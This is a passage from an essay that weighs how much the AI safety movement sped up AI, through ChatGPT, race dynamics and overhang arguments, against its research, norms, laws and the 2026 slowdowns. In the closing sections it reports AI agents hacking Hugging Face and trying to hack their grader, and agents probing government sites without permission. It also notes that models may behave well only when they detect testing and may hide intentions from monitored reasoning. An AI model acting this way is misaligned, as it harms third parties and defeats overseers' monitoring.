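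He also thought each of these dollars mattered three to five times as much as an average dollar spent on AI, because the money that followed ChatGPT would go disproportionately to companies trying to build AGI. Much AI spending goes to applications, which he guessed did a tenth as much per dollar to bring AGI closer as research aimed directly at AGI. He said he was hugely uncertain about these multipliers. Habryka had been warning for two years that RLHF would help companies sell AI, so a large effect would prove him right.

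Christiano first said that it wasn't reasonable to treat the release as a $10 billion increase in investment. Part of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding about total investment. Habryka was counting about $100 billion a year for start-ups and new organisations, plus $100 billion to $400 billion spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. An extra $10 billion would increase that total of $200 billion to $500 billion by 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he would probably accept that.

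He guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase happened in only one year. Overall, he thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He added that the number of people the release drew into the field might matter more than the date.

The two ended up fairly close on the dollar amount but still disagreed about the money's effect. Habryka wanted to give some weight to the less likely possibility that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, which an estimate of a few weeks doesn't account for.

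### A one-off increase or faster growth

A simple model shows why this matters so much. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that powerful AI arrives when the yearly inputs to AI research (money, chips and people) reach a certain level, and that these inputs grow exponentially at a rate g. If some event raises them by a share s and the increase lasts, they reach that level earlier by:

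time saved = ln(1 + s) / g years

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If inputs double every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69. A lasting increase of 3% then saves 0.0296 / 0.693 = 0.043 years, which is 16 days. An increase of 2% saves 10 days, and one of 5% saves 26 days. Christiano's one to two weeks is close to what the formula gives if inputs triple every year instead.

The same formula can be applied to Habryka's numbers. His $15 billion is 3% to 7.5% of the total. If each dollar counts three to five times, that is like increasing inputs by 9% to 38%, which saves six weeks to five and a half months when inputs double every year. Most of the difference between his estimate and Christiano's at this stage comes from the multiplier.

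Now suppose the event makes inputs grow by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2. The same thousandfold growth then takes ln 1000 / ln 2.2 = 8.8 years rather than ln 1000 / ln 2 = 10.0 years. This saves 1.2 years, about 28 times as much as the lasting 3% increase saves. Yet after the first year, inputs would be only 10% higher than without the event, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary good year.

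This is also why the small chance Habryka describes deserves some weight. A one-in-ten chance that ChatGPT raised growth in this way would alone add about six weeks to the expected effect.

But the 1.2 years assumes that nothing else would have raised the growth rate. Christiano thought people would soon have found out how good language models had become anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. That was three and a half months after ChatGPT, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out. If growth would have risen from g to a faster rate h after a delay of D in any case, the event saves only:

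time saved = D × (1 − g / h)

This can never be more than D. With a delay of 3.5 months and growth rising from 2 to 2.2 times a year, it is 13 days. The table compares the possibilities. Its first row assumes that the date powerful AI arrives depends on the total inputs up to then, because otherwise a temporary increase would usually save no time.

| What the event does, if inputs were doubling every year | Time saved |
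|---|---|
| Adds 3% for one year, which ends five years before powerful AI arrives | 6 hours |
| Raises growth to 2.2 times a year, 3.5 months before something else would have | 13 days |
| Adds 3% for good | 16 days |
| Raises growth to 4 times a year, 3.5 months before something else would have | 53 days |
| Raises growth to 2.2 times a year, when nothing else would have | 1.2 years |

People who think ChatGPT sped up AI development by a few weeks and people who think it did so by a year may agree about how much money came in. They disagree about whether the release changed the growth of the whole industry, and about how soon another product would have done the same. Christiano attributed this disagreement to a general difference in outlook. He tends to think that underlying conditions determine how a technology develops, and he thinks Habryka gives more weight to chance and to particular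 decisions.

Spending did take off. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment accounted for 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. So something raised the growth rate of spending, and Habryka was right to worry about more than a single increase of $10 billion. The figure doesn't show whether the same boom would have started a few months later without ChatGPT. It probably would have, since GPT-4 was ready and Anthropic and DeepMind both had their own chatbots. If the boom would have come only a few months later, then on the table's assumptions the release sped up AI development by between two weeks and two months, which overlaps with Christiano's range. A speedup of a year or more is plausible only for earlier steps, such as the founding of OpenAI or the decision to scale up GPT-2, because the next company may have been years behind.

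### Adding up the causes

Christiano had another objection to the $10 billion. People also credit the AI boom to the existence of OpenAI, Google's decision not to scale up language models aggressively, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising success of transformers and the release of GPT-3. Christiano argued that the causes of the variation in AI investment have to add up to 100% of it, "not 100000%", and that they would add up to far more than 100% if each of these got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT.

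Habryka responded with a rough estimate. He guessed that AI investment can differ by about 50% from one year to another, and that about half of this difference depends on which products take off. For 2023, that meant $50 billion to $125 billion depended on which products took off. An effect of $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount, which is a lot for one product but not absurd for the most successful one.

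Christiano then made a correction in Habryka's favour. Independent causes can push investment up or down and partly cancel, so the squares of their sizes add up, rather than the sizes themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². Christiano's objection therefore doesn't rule out a $10 billion effect from ChatGPT, but it still counts against anyone who gives several events most of the credit.

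The causes in this history aren't independent. OpenAI had to exist before it could build GPT-3, and it needed something like GPT-3 before it could release ChatGPT. Suppose mass-market chatbots would have arrived a year later if any one of the three had been missing. Each then brought chatbots forward by a year, but together they may not have brought them forward by three. Anyone who adds up separate estimates for Thiel's cheque, OpenAI, GPT-3 and RLHF is likely to count some of the same months more than once.

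Adding up each team's effect can also give too low a total when a safety-minded team's closest competitors are safety-minded too, as Ngo thinks they were with ChatGPT. Each team then speeds up development very little on its own, even if together they speed it up a lot.

One commenter on *What just happened?* suggested that the movement as a whole had brought AI forward by 24 to 48 months at most, but gave no calculation for the figure. The commenter was arguing against the idea that the movement had brought AI forward by five years or even decades, and pointed out that unrelated organisations had begun to scale up neural networks as early as 2012.

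It is still worth comparing with Christiano's few days. If each of the 100 people who accelerated AI the most had saved five days, and their contributions added up, the total would be about 16 months. Many of those people, such as Radford, had no connection with the movement. For the movement to have sped up AI by two years or more, it would have to have done something with a larger effect than all its members' research combined, such as starting the investment boom much earlier than anyone else would have.

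### What a six-week delay is worth

Forecasters have also estimated the effect of slowing down, which gives a rough check on these figures. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks. The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect.

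By these estimates, Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI by only about two and a half days, or 6% of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic is postponing only one training run while the rest of its research continues, and it can use what it learns in the meantime when the run begins. Christiano thinks his four years at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a similar amount.

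A shorter delay can have a larger effect if a company repeats it. As an experiment, Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI systems increasingly improve their successors, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait is a third as long as the training run's postponement, but its effect is at least five times as large, because it slows the process that makes AI development speed up. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period that would start at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

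The AI Futures Project wants governments to agree on a slowdown of many years, so a low figure for a voluntary delay helps its argument that companies must do much more. But the group gave Anthropic credit for the waiting period and said its low figure was probably too low, so it doesn't seem to have skewed the results to make the company look bad. The waiting-period figures are medians with a very wide range.

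If the same reasoning works in reverse, a safety researcher who got one large model trained six weeks early brought dangerous AI forward by days. That seems about right for most of the models the movement's members have worked on. It is probably much too low for GPT-3, because training it in 2020 showed other companies that scaling worked, which they didn't yet believe. They all believe it now, so Lifland's estimate for one more training run in 2027 leaves out the effect of convincing them, which would have mattered most in 2020.

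## Does it matter more that AI came sooner, that competition grew or that different companies lead?

A speedup of a few weeks, or even a year, does harm mainly by taking away time that people would have used to make AI safer. More competition can do harm even if AI comes no sooner, because it changes how companies use the time they have. A change in which companies lead can make things better or worse, depending on who would have led instead.

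### Less time to prepare

Research on hard problems takes years, and so does passing a law. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's governments gave it final approval in May 2024. If powerful AI arrives a year sooner, a legislature that works at that speed loses about a third of the time it needs.

But some years matter more for safety than others. Researchers learn more from AI systems that actually show a problem than from guesses about future ones, and politicians take more interest when voters are using the technology. So losing some time early on might be worthwhile if it gains some later, when AI is close to being dangerous. This is the idea behind the most common argument that speeding up AI can make it safer.

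### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could allow a sudden jump in AI ability later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed the possibility in 2008. Some people later argued that companies should use up this potential early, so that progress would be slower when AI became dangerous.

*What just happened?* quotes two versions of this argument from Paul Christiano. In one, he says that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. He also thinks it is much better for the first AI able to transform society to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company already spending $10 billion can't easily spend ten times more. He even thinks the world would be safer if somebody had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million and on worse computers, because further progress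 would then have been slow and easier to regulate.

In 2023 he put rough numbers on this for agents built from language models. He guessed that speeding up their development by one day would give back half a day later, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that a day near powerful AI is worth about two earlier days. The net effect, measured in early days, is then:

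(days given back × value of a later day) − 1

With Christiano's guesses this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the speedup does no net harm even though AI arrives half a day sooner. If no time is regained, the whole day is lost, but if 0.9 days are regained, the world gains the equivalent of 0.8 days. Christiano was unsure whether the overall effect was good, and he strongly discouraged people from speeding up agents for the sake of safety.

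Richard Ngo's main objection in *What just happened?* is that people applied the argument to whatever they already wanted to speed up. They defended faster work on algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back later. Sam Altman, for example, told Ngo in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang in computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power that was supposed to limit progress.

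Chips were the most plausible limit, because factories take years to build. But Ngo points out that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in producing oil and gas. He also notes that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the idea of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves by finding better algorithms for existing chips. In that case a shortage of new chips wouldn't slow them down much, and work meant to use up the overhang would have brought the danger closer. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that people who do can't also rely on chips to slow AI down.

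One reader replied that they can, up to a point, because an earlier takeoff would have fewer chips to run on. Suppose the number of chips doubles every year, and AI systems do research at a speed proportional to the number of chips they have. If their takeoff starts two years early, they have a quarter of the chips, and a takeoff that would have lasted six months lasts two years. It still ends six months sooner, but people have four times as long to react during it. But if the same boom also quadruples the supply of chips, the takeoff lasts six months again and ends two years sooner.

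This makes the overhang argument a poor defence of ChatGPT, which helped start the boom in chip spending. It is a better defence of research that used chips people already had. Even Sam Marks of Anthropic, who defends much of Christiano's other reasoning, wrote that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

The reply about software may be weaker than it looks, though. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence. For example, AI systems might still have to wait for new data or for experiments in the physical world. If this is right, something other than algorithms may still limit the pace. Defenders of a particular speedup would have to identify that limit and show that the speedup didn't also ease it.

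### Visible and hidden problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, the cryptographer who declined to invest in Anthropic, argues that solving the safety problems that company leaders and politicians easily understand leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. He thinks leaders are unlikely to release an AI while problems they understand remain unsolved, but may release it without noticing the obscure ones, so solving the problems they understand brings the release forward. He concludes that working on problems that are very easy to understand may do more harm than good, and that making an obscure problem understandable is almost as useful as solving it.

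A chatbot that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon is a visible problem. A hidden one might be an AI that faithfully follows its owners' mistaken moral views. No customer complains about that, and it's hard to say what a solution would look like.

In August 2026 a reader of *What just happened?* argued that companies will eventually fix faults that cost them money, and that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face will eventually get the attention of chief executives and politicians. People will then have about the same amount of time to respond, whether the incident happens in 2026 or 2029. In the reader's view, safety researchers who help companies reach that point earlier gain nothing afterwards and lose three years in which they could have studied the hidden problems.

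The weak point is the assumption that leaders will wait for visible problems to be fixed before releasing AI. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had praised Hitler. Another of Ngo's readers pointed out that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it, but not obvious enough for the world to stop until it is solved. Only a stop would guarantee researchers the time they need. If companies release AI with visible faults anyway, having a solution ready early could prevent harm.

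This reader still accepted a weaker version of the argument, that one more researcher makes less difference to a problem companies already want to solve. That seems right, and it counts against much of the work on RLHF. Christiano's best reply is that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem before they can start on a hidden one, though most of the methods he hoped to build on RLHF haven't appeared.

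### The race after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release was partly a result of competition, as well as a cause of it. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, cites a *Forbes* report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialised products. OpenAI reversed that decision in November, after those products failed to impress its staff and public interest in AI had surged. Much of that interest came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the start-up Stability AI had released for anyone to download.

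Altman was already thinking about how to keep rivals out. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board with a plan to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", and wrote that the release would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison reproduces the passage.

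The passage doesn't mention safety. The plan might have reduced the number of competitors, which is usually good for safety, but only by giving everyone a model that OpenAI could never take back. When Meta released a language model to researchers in February 2023, copies were circulating freely online within about a week. OpenAI didn't carry out the plan at the time, so the email is good evidence of how Altman thought about rivals, but not of any effect on them.

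ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and the largest companies reacted within weeks:

- In December Google's managers declared a "code red", according to the *New York Times*, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved teams onto AI products. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back to review the plans.
- On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion.
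- On 6 February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft presented its new Bing the next day, and Satya Nadella said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".
- On 21 March Google opened Bard to the public in the US and Britain.
- On 20 April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Demis Hassabis in charge.

Google had kept its chatbots from the public for more than two years, but it released one less than four months after ChatGPT came out. The change came from its executives accepting more risk, since Google already had the technology. The *New York Times* reported in January that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and had created a "green lane" to speed up ethical review of AI products. In March, two of Google's reviewers tried to stop the release of its chatbot, Bard, because they thought it made false and dangerous statements.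 Google released it anyway, describing it as an experiment.

### How rivalry can cut safety work without changing dates

Suppose two companies can't train their next models until a shipment of chips arrives in January. If they weren't competing, each might put 40 of its 100 engineers on safety tests while it waits. If they are close rivals, each may move 30 of those 40 to improving its product. Both models would still come out on the same day as without competition, but each company would have only a quarter as many people testing its model for safety.

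*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this kind of pressure mathematically. Each team in the model has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, knowing that precautions will slow it down. The first to finish wins, and the fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. The danger can grow as more teams join, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. It also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a clear reason to take fewer precautions. The model assumes that only the winner matters, which is too simple for companies that share a market, but the pressure it describes is much like what Google's reviewers faced.

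More rivals also make it harder to agree to slow down. If each company has an 80% chance of keeping to an agreement, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that two companies will both keep to it, but only a 33% chance that five all will.

Oliver Habryka worried in early 2023 that governments would find AI much harder to regulate once both Google and Microsoft were fully committed to it. Another participant in the same discussion replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. Both have a point, since a big company may support paperwork rules and still oppose any that would delay its products.

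Competition can also improve safety when customers notice failures. Bard made a mistake about a telescope in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. After Bing's chatbot threatened users, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. But customers can't reward a company for preventing a failure they don't know about, so competition draws effort away from the hidden problems that Wei Dai worries about most.

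### Who would have led instead?

Without the AI safety movement, Google would most likely have led AI development, since it had the researchers, the chips and a working chatbot by 2020. With no serious rival, it would probably have moved slowly in public, as it did until ChatGPT. It feared embarrassment and damage to its search business, and those fears can make a company cautious even if it isn't worried about extinction. The main drawback is secrecy, since Google might have built very capable systems for its own use while outsiders had little idea how far it had got. One company would also have held most of the power.

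Meta would probably have been a riskier leader. It has published the weights of many of its models, which lets independent researchers study them but also lets anyone remove the safeguards. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for most of this period, dismissed the danger of human extinction from AI. But Meta was behind in language models in 2022 and would have had to overtake Google.

A Chinese company was unlikely to lead in those years, because investors in China were reluctant to fund huge models without a clear use. The Chinese government requires companies to register public chatbots, but it is at least as concerned with political speech as with losing control of AI.

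The argument that it is better to have the current companies in the lead rests on the claim that founders who worry about AI behave differently. One of Ngo's readers asked what would have happened if everyone worried about extinction had stayed out of the industry. The reader thought that Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would still have developed AI, though more slowly, but no chief executive would have warned about it. People who asked politicians to act would have looked like outsiders, and the companies would have campaigned against them.

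That is a real advantage, but it concerns what founders say. Chatbot releases offer a rough test of what they do. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic was holding back a chatbot for fear of a race, and Google was holding one back for fear of embarrassment. After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023 and Google released Bard a week later, so their different fears made almost no difference to the timing once a rival had acted. xAI is another reason to doubt that founders who talk about the risks run more careful companies. Few founders have talked about extinction for longer than Elon Musk, yet xAI has been among the least careful of the large AI companies.

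Worry did affect some decisions that cost the companies money, including Anthropic's choice to wait. But that choice also shows how restraint can backfire. A reader of *What just happened?* called it one of the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety, because without it Claude might now be the chatbot the general public uses, and politicians might listen more to Anthropic and less to OpenAI. When another reader asked how that would help, the first admitted that it depended on whether Anthropic would have used its influence any better.

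Ngo adds that Anthropic's leaders rarely discuss how they helped create the situation. Dario Amodei helped OpenAI get ahead, and he now presents Anthropic's success partly as protection against less careful rivals. If Anthropic is a better leader than OpenAI, the movement can take credit for that improvement only if it also counts the earlier work that made OpenAI a leader.

### Are language models a safer kind of AI?

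The movement may also have changed what kind of AI came first. Around 2018 DeepMind's small AGI team was training agents to control bodies in simulated worlds. According to *What just happened?*, the team spent some time building a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating one another, somewhat as animals had. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. Several people argued at the time that language models were a safer route to AGI, so speeding up their development would be good for safety.

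There are good reasons to think they were right about the comparison. An agent that learns only by winning a game may find a strategy that no person would have thought of or wanted. A language model learns from human writing, so it starts with some grasp of what people mean and what they find acceptable. It can also work through a task in written steps, so people can read them and stop it. Christiano thinks an agent that plans in this way is much safer than an equally able one whose methods nobody can follow. Marks agrees that things could have been worse, for example if AI systems gave no readable account of their thoughts.

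Ngo replies that language models turned out to be the main thing missing from AI, so anyone who sped them up sped up AI. He also doubts that the argument was sincere, since people who feared reinforcement learning should have been the last to apply it to language models, yet safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all did.

The second reply is too hasty, because a little reinforcement learning on top of a language model, with a penalty for changing the model too much, is very different from training an agent in Gaia. But developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022, which could make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Ngo's first reply is stronger. Language models made the world safer only if agents from simulated worlds would otherwise have become dangerous at about the same time, and DeepMind's agents showed little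 sign of that. If such agents would have taken another twenty years to become dangerous, choosing the safer route also meant giving up most of that time.

### Comparing the effects

Competition probably matters most. Most of the speedups were short, and slower progress later may make up for part of them. Leading companies do differ, but they differ less when a rival is close, as in March 2023. Competition determines whether a company can use its time on safety and whether a careful leader can stay careful. However, a speedup of several years could outweigh everything else.

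The table rates the size of each effect, regardless of whether it was good or bad. In the "Sooner" column, small means powerful AI arrives less than three months sooner, and medium means three months to a year sooner.

| Event | Sooner | More competition | Change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founding | Small: deep learning advanced in 2012 without it. Medium confidence | Medium: it gave Musk a rival to fear, though Google would have worried him anyway. Medium confidence | Medium: Hassabis now runs Google's AI research, but Google would have been a leader without him. High confidence |
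| OpenAI's founding | Medium: a model like GPT-3 might have come one to three years later, but latecomers would have caught up partly. Low confidence | Large: no other independent company was trying to match DeepMind. High confidence | Large: Google would probably have led in language models. Medium confidence |
| ChatGPT | Small: GPT-4 was ready and rivals had chatbots. Medium confidence | Large: Google and Microsoft changed their plans within weeks. High confidence | Medium: OpenAI won the consumer market before Anthropic or Google entered it. High confidence |
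| Anthropic's founding | Medium: it added little before 2024 but has pushed rivals since. Low confidence | Large: it became a third strong competitor and a major buyer of chips. High confidence | Large: it now competes with OpenAI and Google for first place. High confidence |

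## What did the movement achieve for safety, and how should it be counted?

The AI safety movement also produced research, company rules, government institutes and laws. In the autumn of 2026 the leading companies began to slow down, partly for reasons the movement had been giving for years. Counting these gains, like counting the speedup, requires asking who else would have done the work, and how soon.

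### Research

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Chris Olah, who worked at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, led a group that traced small mechanisms in detail. One of them, the *induction head*, is a part of a transformer that completes repeated patterns. If "Harriet Vane" appeared earlier in a text and the latest word is "Harriet", the induction head finds the earlier "Harriet" and makes the word that followed it, "Vane", more likely. Richard Ngo, who is scathing about most company research, praises this early work in *What just happened?*. Sam Marks of Anthropic replied that many people in the field think it is full of shoddy work and illusory progress.

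University researchers were already studying the inner workings of image networks, so interpretability research would have existed without the movement. But few products depended on it, and the movement supplied much of the money and many of the people for interpreting language models.

The movement deserves more credit for tests of dangerous abilities. METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the research centre that Paul Christiano started after he left OpenAI. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the project tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and gather money without help, and found that it couldn't. A company has hardly any commercial reason to run such a test, unlike a test of whether its chatbot insults people.

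Safety researchers can take less credit for the fact that models reason in text people can read. Developers have models write out their reasoning because it makes the models better at hard problems. The movement contributed by using that text to catch misbehaviour and by warning developers against training that makes it less reliable. If a developer punishes a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to keep the intention but stop writing it down. In *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), the safety researcher Lawrence Chan judged that the written reasoning of OpenAI's models, at least, was still fairly honest and useful for monitoring.

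Researchers also test how models behave, but models increasingly notice that they are being tested, and some of their good behaviour may depend on noticing. Chan still found it plausible that many of the results hold outside the tests. Any company selling AI agents would want to know whether they misbehave, because customers would complain, but few would have thought to check whether a model behaves well only when it suspects a test.

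### Norms

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did three chief executives, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The statement committed nobody to anything, but it made extinction much easier for politicians to mention. The movement wrote the statement, but it became news because the three chief executives signed it, and two of them ran companies that might not have existed without the movement.

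METR and Anthropic also developed the *responsible scaling policy*. A company with such a policy says in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and promises to stop if its safeguards aren't good enough. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Amodei calls this kind of imitation a race to the top. One way he encourages it, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is by asking recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

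The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits mention safety mainly to fit in at Anthropic.

The policies grew weaker as competition intensified. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In early 2026 Anthropic, which had started the practice, dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. Many companies' policies had never mentioned withdrawing a model. The movement created a norm of testing for dangerous abilities and publishing the results, but not a dependable norm of stopping when safeguards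 fall short.

### Laws and institutions

Britain opened the first government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The movement had argued for this kind of testing, and provided senior staff such as Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung. Without the movement, a British government might still have set up some AI body after ChatGPT, but it would have struggled to find people who could test the largest models. Chan notes that most such institutes have survived and many have grown.

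The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but barely covered general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that asked for these models to be included. ChatGPT then made the gap obvious, so European lawmakers would probably have added some rules for them anyway. The movement's influence is clearest in the extra duties for the largest models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, The Next Web, August 2026).

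In the United States the states acted first. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 after OpenAI and others opposed it. The same state senator, Scott Wiener, then wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Three state laws now deal with catastrophic risk:

| Law | Main duties for large developers | In force |
|---|---|---|
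| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

These details come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Without the movement, the states would still have passed AI laws, because voters dislike AI for ordinary reasons such as lost jobs and high electricity bills. Those laws would mostly have dealt with data centres, faked videos and children's use of chatbots. No one else is likely to have secured a duty to plan for catastrophe so soon.

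### The slowdowns of autumn 2026

The companies began to slow down after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". At the end of the month, staff of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*. More than 1,100 employees signed, including Amodei, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics asked why an industry that wanted to stop needed the government's help.

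On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training for several weeks, after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

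In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

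He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

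OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, this time after its agents probed government websites without permission, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent and "didn't quite meet the bar" for unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before they continue it, as an airline or nuclear operator might.

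Finally, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and other safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Forecasters expect the delay itself to postpone dangerous AI by only days.

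### Would the companies have slowed down anyway?

Some of this would have happened in any industry. A company whose software breaks into another company has to find out why, if only because of lawyers, regulators and customers. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so a pause in training may have set it back less than usual.

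But an ordinary company would probably have fixed the test environment and carried on. Microsoft did much the same in 2023, when it limited the length of conversations after its chatbot threatened users. In 2026 the companies stopped training models that no customer had seen, and asked for their rivals to be slowed down too. That makes sense only to people who think the training itself can be dangerous. The movement had already prepared a response. OpenAI could point to a "Critical" level because it had copied the idea of such thresholds three years earlier, and METR was ready to investigate the attack.

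Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that the movement made a difference, since no accident forced it. The company postponed its next product less than two weeks after selling shares to the public, when it had new reasons to please investors. A company that cared only about investors would hardly have done that.

Even the movement's enemies give it credit. In *INVESTIGATION*, an article for the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, Justin Wang (2026) accuses effective altruists of planning a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown through a network of charities, research groups and political committees. The newspaper, which Peter Thiel helped to found, is hostile to the movement. Such a campaign could have shaped the reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but it can't have caused the attack.

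So OpenAI would probably have paused briefly even without the movement, but the letter, the joint call for a slower pace and Anthropic's delay probably would not have happened. Their value depends on what follows, because the pauses so far add up to weeks. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces are still pushing the industry to go faster. The movement's closeness to the companies is also a handicap. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, finds that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates who came from inside it.

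In his September essay, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he's right, the early speedups did little harm. But people could have used those years to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate with China, and in 2026 they had to start much of that work in a hurry.

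### One rule for costs and benefits

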